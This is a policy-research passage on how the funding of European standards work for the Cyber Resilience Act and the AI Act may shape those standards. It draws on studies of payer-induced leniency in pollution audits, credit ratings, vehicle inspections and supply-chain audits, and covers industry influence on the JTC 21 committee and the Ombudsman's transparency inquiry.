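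These grants pay rapporteurs, who draft a standard, collect comments and try to find consensus in the working group. ETSI's *STF 701* (2025) budgets €778,500 for outside experts over the 15 months of STAN4CR2 and mentions a shortage of cybersecurity expertise. A separate programme, described in CYBERSTAND.eu's *D3.1 Experts' application package* (2025), offers another €1.5 million in EU funding for CRA standards.

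ETSI and its partners applied for a third grant in early 2026, and the funding agency was still assessing the application in late February. ETSI's *STF 714* (2026) budgets €1,227,500 for ETSI's part over seven months, including 13 rapporteurs at about €1,000 a day. They would spend 806 days on drafts and comments and 273 days on outreach, an average of 83 days each. A rapporteur would earn about €83,000 on average, roughly ten times the average StandICT grant. Such a sum can replace an employer's support instead of just covering travel.

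The application gives some evidence that volunteers would not have been enough. The reason it gives for the outreach budget is that neither ETSI's staff nor its voluntary members could provide the expertise. It also reports that one rapporteur had not been enough for six drafts on industrial products, and requests a second.

It is less clear how much time the grants have saved. The projects aimed to deliver essential standards by 11 December 2026, a year before the CRA applies. The first appeared on 18 November, and more than 30 others were in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had opened the approval process in August for 17 standards on individual product types.

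Most of the standards for particular products will probably miss the target. They were originally due on 30 October 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) proposed moving that deadline to 31 December because of "procedural and technical complexities".

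The first CRA standard was published 21 months after the Commission's request. The first AI Act standard took about three years, even though CEN-CENELEC received grants for that work too. The CRA committees could build on earlier cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, so the grants may not explain the difference in speed.

Manufacturers also have an unusually strong reason to want these standards soon. For some important products, such as password managers, a manufacturer can assess its own compliance only if it follows a harmonised standard or an equivalent approved by the EU. Otherwise, it has to pay a notified body to do the assessment. A company that might otherwise delay a strict standard may therefore prefer to finish it, which could speed up the work even without a grant.

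The grants have made it easier for organisations with no product at stake to lead the drafting. CTTC, a telecommunications research centre in Catalonia, is the rapporteur for one of the product standards under STAN4CR2. The Commission reports that hundreds of experts are involved, but that figure doesn't show how many work for manufacturers. A grant also doesn't guarantee independence, since a rapporteur may also have clients in the industry. The planned webinars and workshops can help small firms and open-source developers comment on a draft, but most will still lack the time to defend their comments in the working group.

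A paid rapporteur can't make a standard strict on their own, because the working group has to endorse the draft. The Commission also checks the text separately. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), some drafts had reached a second or third assessment by June. The Commission also said that existing standards for digital certificates were not sufficient for the CRA. A researcher could test whether the grants affect strictness by comparing early and final drafts and checking whether funded rapporteurs retained strict clauses that manufacturers wanted to remove.

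According to the same minutes, the Commission is working out when a certificate from the EU's scheme based on Common Criteria will create a presumption of conformity with the CRA. A verdict from a laboratory that the vendor chose and paid could then have legal force, even if public money paid for the standard.

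## What happens when the payment of assessors is changed?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested whether fees make assessors lenient by changing how environmental auditors were paid and having independent experts recheck their readings. Studies of bond ratings, vehicle inspections and factory audits come fairly close to such a test, but none was an experiment.

### Ordinary audits in Gujarat

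In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

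As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a price paid about $480 on average, and some reports cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around $800. At those prices, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

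The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, but it did punish plants when it had its own evidence. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its electricity or water cut off at least once. Plants therefore had good reason to want clean reports.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others with the old one.

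Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter earned $700, so the average remained $900.

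This is close to pooled payment, in which the assessed firms pay into a common fund and a third party assigns and pays the assessors. But the researchers raised the money for the fund themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a regulator could collect it from the plants.

### Reported and actual pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The results were especially bad for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did.

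The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' under both systems. The figures for all pollutants under the new system are approximate because they are derived from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit** | | |
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Measured by colleges | 19% | 14% |
| **All pollutants, readings within the limit** | | |
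| Reported by auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Measured by colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |

The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit, so honest reporting does not explain why so many of the auditors' readings did. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the government had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

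The auditors also reported some very clean plants as only just compliant. This didn't help those plants, so the auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything. Under the old system, auditors therefore skimped on measurement as well as favouring the plants.

Under the new system, the gap between reported and actual compliance fell by about 80%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. Auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit, so some false reporting clearly continued.

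To test whether the improvement came from better auditors joining the new system, the researchers looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. A similar comparison using only rechecked readings pointed the same way, but it included so few readings that the result could be due to chance.

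### Cleaner plants, but few more within the limit

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution.

Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

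The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain the small rise. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. Honest audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit had little reason to, because serious punishment became likely only at much higher levels of pollution.

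### How much was due to payment?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of changing how auditors are paid, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to be useless alone. For example, paying auditors from a central fund would do little good if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor.

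A higher fee alone would probably not have helped much either. The researchers estimate that taking real readings instead of inventing them would have cost an auditor about $520 more per audit, while the new system paid only about $420 more than the old one. An auditor who expected no rechecks would have made more money by accepting the higher fee and still inventing readings.

Some evidence suggests that the rechecks and bonuses had effects of their own. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, but rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges rechecked one of their clients, even though plants still chose and paid them. Both findings are tentative because the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses or design the rechecks to test this effect.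 Still, they suggest that checking can make an assessor stricter even if the client continues to pay.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

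A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four years between these changes to study how ratings depend on who pays for them.

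A study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this reduced interest costs by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for a bond of roughly $51 million. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds with lower credit quality, as one would expect if it wanted to please the issuers who mattered most to its income or had the most to gain from a better rating.

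This study isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does, because S&P changed who paid without also introducing random assignment or rechecks. But the Gujarat researchers had actual measurements as their benchmark, while Jiang and colleagues had only another agency's opinion, so a higher rating could also be a more accurate one.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. The more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher later profits, and these agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. On this view, S&P had been too harsh before it began charging issuers in 1974 because it knew too little.

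The pattern across bonds doesn't show which explanation is right, since private information may also be most useful for lower-quality bonds. Both could be partly right, and later research is mixed. Sam Bonsall and colleagues argue, in a study reported by Penn State, that issuer-paid agencies behave responsibly to protect their reputations. But Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demanded higher interest when an issuer-paid agency rated a bond more favourably than an investor-paid one did, so investors apparently did not think the issuer-paid agency simply knew more.

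A research summary from the Review of Finance also reports that rating agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of asset earned them the most money. In 2005, structured products, which bundle many loans, earned the agencies 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds did, but by 2009 corporate bonds earned them more.

Making investors pay again wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want these bonds but must hold more capital against those with poor ratings, so they benefit from high ratings too. An agency's owners can also influence its ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies more favourably than S&P did when Moody's two largest shareholders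 had invested in them. A regulator that changes who pays therefore also needs to consider what result the new payer would prefer.

### Inspection stations with rivals nearby

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emission controls work. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete for customers only in other ways, such as passing cars that should fail.

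Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with one more rival nearby, roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

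Garages in busy areas might differ from others in ways unrelated to leniency, but several details suggest that they were competing for customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.
- Rivals had almost no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- Rivals raised the pass rates of cars from 2000 or earlier, but had little effect on newer ones, which were harder to pass fraudulently.

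The difference between older and newer cars comes from how many unfinished checks the test allows. An inspector connects to the car's computer and reads any stored faults. A mechanic can erase the faults beforehand, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the computer has finished its checks. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two unfinished checks, while newer cars were allowed only one.

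Failing a car could also cost a garage more than the price of a test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer could spend more than $2,000 a year on service and repairs. The hope of repeat business might tempt an AI auditor in the same way, although a garage has thousands of customers and can absorb the loss of one.

This study is evidence about assessor shopping rather than payment, since the driver paid whether a garage had ten rivals or none. The researchers had no independent retests to identify individual false passes. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed. Those estimates are for older tests that were easier to manipulate, but they suggest that a garage without nearby rivals may be quite lenient too.

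Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved also lost ground in the market, but only if they faced competition. Competition could both encourage and discourage misconduct if customers punish misconduct they dislike and reward misconduct that helps them, such as the leniency a driver with a faulty car usually wants from an inspector.

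### The same factory with a different payer

Large brands often hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

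When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The statistical model compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the result. All the audits came from one auditing company, so the result can't come from factories switching to a more lenient one, and the 8% leaves out most of what a factory might gain by doing so.

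The researchers did not assign the payer at random, however, and recorded who paid in order to adjust their main results. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on a factory's record. But a factory may have started paying around the time its conditions improved. Without an independent inspection, a lower count could mean fewer violations or a more lenient auditor.

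Other features of the audits mattered about as much as who paid. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations. All-male teams recorded fewer than all-female or mixed teams. Each additional training course taken by the team's most highly trained auditor raised the number of recorded violations by 0.14, so about four more courses would offset the effect of having the factory pay. Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The lack of a clear difference is surprising, because the manufacturer in the PIP breast implant case hid evidence before announced visits.

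### From pollution to AI models

These studies are about assessors' verdicts rather than how standards are set. The limit for particulates in Gujarat stayed at 150 milligrams throughout the experiment, and auditors and colleges measured particulates in the same way. The results therefore don't show whether companies that pay for an AI standard make its limit looser or its test easier. But they suggest that an auditor who depends on an AI developer for business may judge it too leniently against an existing threshold, especially if nobody checks the auditor's work. The effect varies so much in size between the studies that none of their figures would be a sensible forecast for AI.

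Some parts of an AI audit are easier to recheck than pollution measurements. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second laboratory can run the same questions on an identical copy of a model. If the first auditor invented the score or left out bad answers, the second laboratory should notice.

Checking whether a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than checking a chimney's emissions. The colleges in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with a standard instrument, but there is no equivalent instrument for hacking skill. Suppose one team spends three days trying to get a model to break into a secure network and fails, while another succeeds after three weeks. The first team may have been honest, or it may have stopped early to please the developer, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Without a trusted measurement, a regulator can't easily pay auditors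 for accuracy.

One way around this is to change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it, a theoretical proposal by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite. For AI, a regulator could secretly give auditors a model that researchers had trained to help with a particular kind of attack. This would test the auditors' honesty and skill together, though real dangers might be harder to find than planted ones.

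The small number of AI developers is another difficulty. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team with 15 plants would have only a 3.5% chance of avoiding rechecks (0.8¹⁵), while an AI auditor with three clients would have a 51% chance (0.8³). A regulator would probably have to recheck most AI audits to create the same pressure. Assigning auditors at random would also change little if only two or three organisations had the skills to do the work.

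In some ways, bond ratings are a better comparison for AI than pollution audits. Rating agencies and AI auditors both have to judge the risk of an event that may never happen, and both may need private information from the company they assess. If developers give more access to auditors they choose themselves, pooled payment could make auditors more independent but less informed, unless auditors also have a right to the information they need.

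Developers would also need a reason to act on a bad audit result. In Gujarat, honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that faced closure or the loss of their electricity. Plants just over the pollution limit mostly carried on as before, and an AI developer that can release a model whatever the auditor concludes is more like them.

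## Who pays for writing AI standards, and has it shaped their content?

The experts who write Europe's AI standards mostly cover their own costs or have an employer who does. Companies and consultancies send many of them, though people dispute how many. The working drafts are confidential, so it is hard to tell whether this has made the standards more lenient. In the best-documented dispute, large technology companies reportedly pushed for an existing international standard but lost.

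### Two committees with overlapping work

In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards, including the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Its five working groups cover strategy, operational subjects such as risk management, engineering subjects such as datasets and bias, societal questions, and cybersecurity. Experts draft the text in the working groups, but only national standards bodies can vote on it, and each body first agrees its position in a national "mirror committee".

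By November 2025, JTC 21 had published or was developing 40 standards, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards, according to Hennessy and Mügge. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), had 82. SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has 51 participating members, including the national bodies of the United States and China. About 20 of SC 42's standards also appear in JTC 21's plans.

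The overlap is deliberate, because CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give priority to international standards that meet European needs. As a result, whoever pays for experts on SC 42 also pays for some of Europe's first drafts. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that a Huawei vice president chaired SC 42. It also identified editors for seven international standards related to JTC 21's work, and six of those editors represented companies. Editors have more control over wording than other members, but these figures don't show how the editors used that control.

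### What a seat costs

The usual way onto JTC 21 is to join a national standards body, pay its membership fee and ask to be part of the national delegation. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, warns in *Ongoing and past projects* that drafting takes a lot of time and that many organisations will have to hire an outside expert. Corporate Europe Observatory says the fee itself is not a significant barrier for a multinational.

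The time required is probably a bigger burden than the expense. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told the investigators that attending meetings and consolidating feedback was a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents. In autumn 2025, SC 42 met for five days in Sydney, and JTC 21 met for four days in Copenhagen less than a month later. None of the contributors to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which follows both committees for civil society groups, could attend the Sydney meeting.

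Membership lists overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and that at most five wrote the standards.

A company with offices in several countries can also join several national delegations. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to voice similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw employees of one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries. Under consensus rules, this can matter more than extra votes would, because a chair may mistake one company's opinion for broad agreement.

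Some interviewees suspected that large companies also paid consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies had no office. Consultants don't have to publicly declare whom they represent, so outsiders can't check this.

Technology companies have also helped to host the committee. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that national bodies choose the venues and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national body.

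These accounts come from just over ten interviews, several of them anonymous. They are consistent with one another and describe tactics that the rules allow, but nearly all are about who attended and how they behaved. Few interviewees linked a company's behaviour to a particular clause.

### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles identified as members. It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

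In January 2025, the European Commission didn't dispute that industry was in the majority. By February 2026, it was citing answers to a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched the questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission referred to it in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

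| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Source of the data | LinkedIn and other public profiles | Experts' own answers |
| People counted | 143 | Not public |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Not public |
| Civil society | 9% | Not public |
| Everyone except companies and consultancies | 45% | Over half, possibly including some consultants |

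The committee's membership may have changed between the two counts, or both counts may be accurate but classify the same people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. If the 24 consultants in its count were classified as independent, companies would have 54 of the 143 seats, or 38%, and everyone else would have 62%. Whether companies have a majority therefore depends on how one classifies the consultants, whose clients are unknown.

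Each count could also be skewed by who is missing from it. Suppose JTC 21 had 200 experts, 110 of them from industry. If half of the industry experts answered the questionnaire and 80% of the others did, industry would give 55 answers and everyone else 72, so industry would appear to have only 43% of the seats instead of 55%. The LinkedIn count could be off in either direction, depending on who lists their committee work there.

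Even the size of the committee is uncertain. The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts in January 2025, while Hennessy and Mügge cite over 1,000 participants, a count that may include people who follow the work less closely.

A public list of members and their employers would settle most of this, but none exists. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The questionnaire results are on the same platform, behind a password. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations in May 2025, officials replied that they had no document listing them.

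Some national bodies publish the members of their AI committees, and these lists are firmer evidence than either count. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's analysis, industry held more than half the seats in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Civil society held 4% of the seats in France and two of 89 in the United Kingdom. National bodies cast the votes in JTC 21, so the make-up of their committees may matter more than that of the working groups.

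### Public and charitable money

EU law recognises four organisations that speak for interests which standards committees tend to neglect. They can take part in JTC 21 but cannot vote. The Commission gives them grants, and its reply to the Ombudsman lists the yearly averages:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
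| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The total is about €4.2 million a year, but it covers all the standards these organisations follow, not just those on AI. Almost two-fifths goes to SBS, whose members are businesses. At an illustrative €100,000 a year per expert, ETUC's whole grant would pay for fewer than four people to cover all the standards that affect workers.

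A Commission evaluation found that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the funding is often insufficient. Both can be true because the funding can cover most of what an organisation spends even if the organisation can afford only one expert.

European grants also don't guarantee the groups they fund a place on international committees. ISO and IEC committees decide case by case whether to admit these groups, and some have rejected ECOS, ETUC and SBS, according to a report that Hennessy and Mügge quote. A consumer group may therefore not see a clause until it reaches Europe, after company experts have negotiated it at SC 42.

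Foundations fill part of the gap. The European AI & Society Fund paid for ANEC to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, who began work in April 2025. It also supported a training session and a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. The Mercator Foundation financed an earlier project by ANEC and BEUC from 2022 to 2024.

Public and charitable money has changed who takes part. The Commission says that JTC 21 has many more civil society experts than other work on product safety. Those experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but they did not name any clause they had changed, so their influence is as hard to verify as the companies'.

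### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. When JTC 21 began work on a standard for this requirement, an international standard on how organisations should manage their AI work, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. It was published in 2023. A Microsoft employee who had edited it at SC 42 also became JTC 21's editor on the subject.

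An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies and the United States pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A multinational would save money if a single standard applied everywhere. Other members objected that the AI Act regulates products, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes. The standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

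The definition of risk can change an assessment's verdict even when the figures stay the same. Suppose a recruitment tool unfairly rejects 500 qualified applicants a year, and its maker expects complaints to cost €20,000 a year and a repair to cost €300,000. If risk means risk to the company, a manager can rank the problem as minor and leave it alone, and an honest assessor may agree. If it means harm to the applicants, the problem is serious even if none of them complains.

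JTC 21 decided to write its own standard, going through the international text line by line and departing from it where necessary. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its objective differed too much from the Act's. The working group unanimously agreed on a European draft in October 2025, which became EN 18286, the quality management standard the Commission has since cited.

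Company influence is better documented in the dispute over quality management than anywhere else in the standard-writing process. The dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but did not lead to a weaker standard. Company influence also need not explain the mismatch between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, since SC 42 wrote the ISO standard for organisations worldwide and before the Act was final.

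The same expert said that nobody had challenged SC 42's definition of risk until JTC 21 examined it against a law. SC 42 had no statute to compare its text with and did not need the Commission to accept it. This suggests that checking a standard against a law can expose a lenient definition even if industry pays most of the drafters.

The expert also claimed more broadly that lobbying by technology companies had often kept SC 42's texts to recommendations because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". If this is true, industry participation directly made the standards less strict. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, said only that many stakeholders prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. But the claim about lobbying rests on a single anonymous source, and an international committee may also settle for recommendations because its members'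 laws differ.

### Drafts that outsiders cannot compare

CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on them. Outside researchers therefore can't use the obvious method of detecting influence, which is to follow a clause on risk, data or bias from the first draft to the published standard and see who asked for each change.

ETUC's newsletter covers the standards' progress but not their wording. In November 2025, the working group on risk management had just dealt with requests to reconsider its definitions and its requirements for a risk management system, and was still working through requests about the risk management process. Members had therefore reopened important passages, but the newsletter doesn't name those members or describe what they wanted. The standards on datasets and bias were further behind. Their working drafts were tentatively due that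 December, two and a half years after the Commission's request.

The draft released for public comment, at a stage called the enquiry, is easier to obtain. The enquiry for EN 18286 ran until January 2026, so a researcher could compare that draft with the published standard, though nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would not cover the earlier negotiations, when members settled the scope and definitions. The unanimous vote on the draft doesn't reveal much about those negotiations, because members may have found a good compromise, or the text may have been descriptive enough that no company expected trouble from it.

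The Commission, which has seen more than outsiders have, had about a dozen officials review all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act in February 2025. Their checklist covered, for example, whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. The main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The first problem could mean the drafters wanted loose obligations, but inexperienced drafters could produce the same fault, and the Commission didn't attribute it to anyone.

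Seven officials have also registered as observers, and two JTC 21 members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened directly when a draft departed from the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this with caution because so few people could confirm it. The Commission will have its own staff assess the finished AI standards instead of the outside consultants it normally uses. The consultancy EY used to do such assessments, but it works for companies in the industry and takes part in JTC 21.

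### Late standards and a faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC were due to adopt the standards by April 2025. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, and by September 2025 the committee's secretariat expected to deliver the first ones in the second half of 2026. The secretariat's presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the large number of experts who were new to drafting.

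Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. Simcoe's research on internet standards makes it plausible that commercial interests slowed JTC 21. But the campaign to widen participation probably slowed it too, by bringing in people who had to learn the procedures. A researcher would need the minutes to separate the two causes, and they are confidential.

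In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. A standard can now skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. The boards also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then give final comments. According to the law firm CMS, these drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

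CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) promised that the standards would still be inclusive and of high quality. Critics replied that a smaller group of drafters weakens consensus. Many of them blamed officials rather than companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*, for example, attributes the change to pressure from the Commission.

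The change may also affect who has influence. The most active experts are likely to be those whose employers give them the most time, so small groups could favour large companies on bias and data, where consumer groups have the most at stake. But a company has fewer chances to stall a text in a small group. The effect depends on which experts do the drafting, and outsiders have no list of them either.

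Legislators have also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. This gives a provider of, say, a recruitment tool another 16 months before it must meet them, which matters more than most disputes over the wording of a clause.

However, not every company gains when standards are missing. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, points out that businesses without a harmonised standard often face costly third-party assessments. Small companies may find these harder to afford than multinationals do.

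### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and release the committee's minutes, as the Commission does for its own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The public has a right to read harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. In its defence, the Commission argued that minutes and drafts can stay confidential because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard. The EU's Court of Justice has not decided whether the public interest also requires the release of minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*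 (2026).

The Commission also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that anyone proposing to disclose the membership or documents of working groups would have to consider the effect on the two bodies' business model. Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, and protecting that income makes it harder to find out whether outside money has influenced the texts. The commercial argument is much weaker for a list of members' employers than for a draft, because publishing the list would not reduce sales of standards.

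The Commission also rejected the rules on conflicts of interest that apply to its expert groups. Those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to ban such experts, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't declare who pays them.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office issued a public statement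 headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission's supervision of the process but does not determine whether industry dominated the committee or weakened a standard. The suggestions could help outsiders answer those questions, though the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow them.

### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

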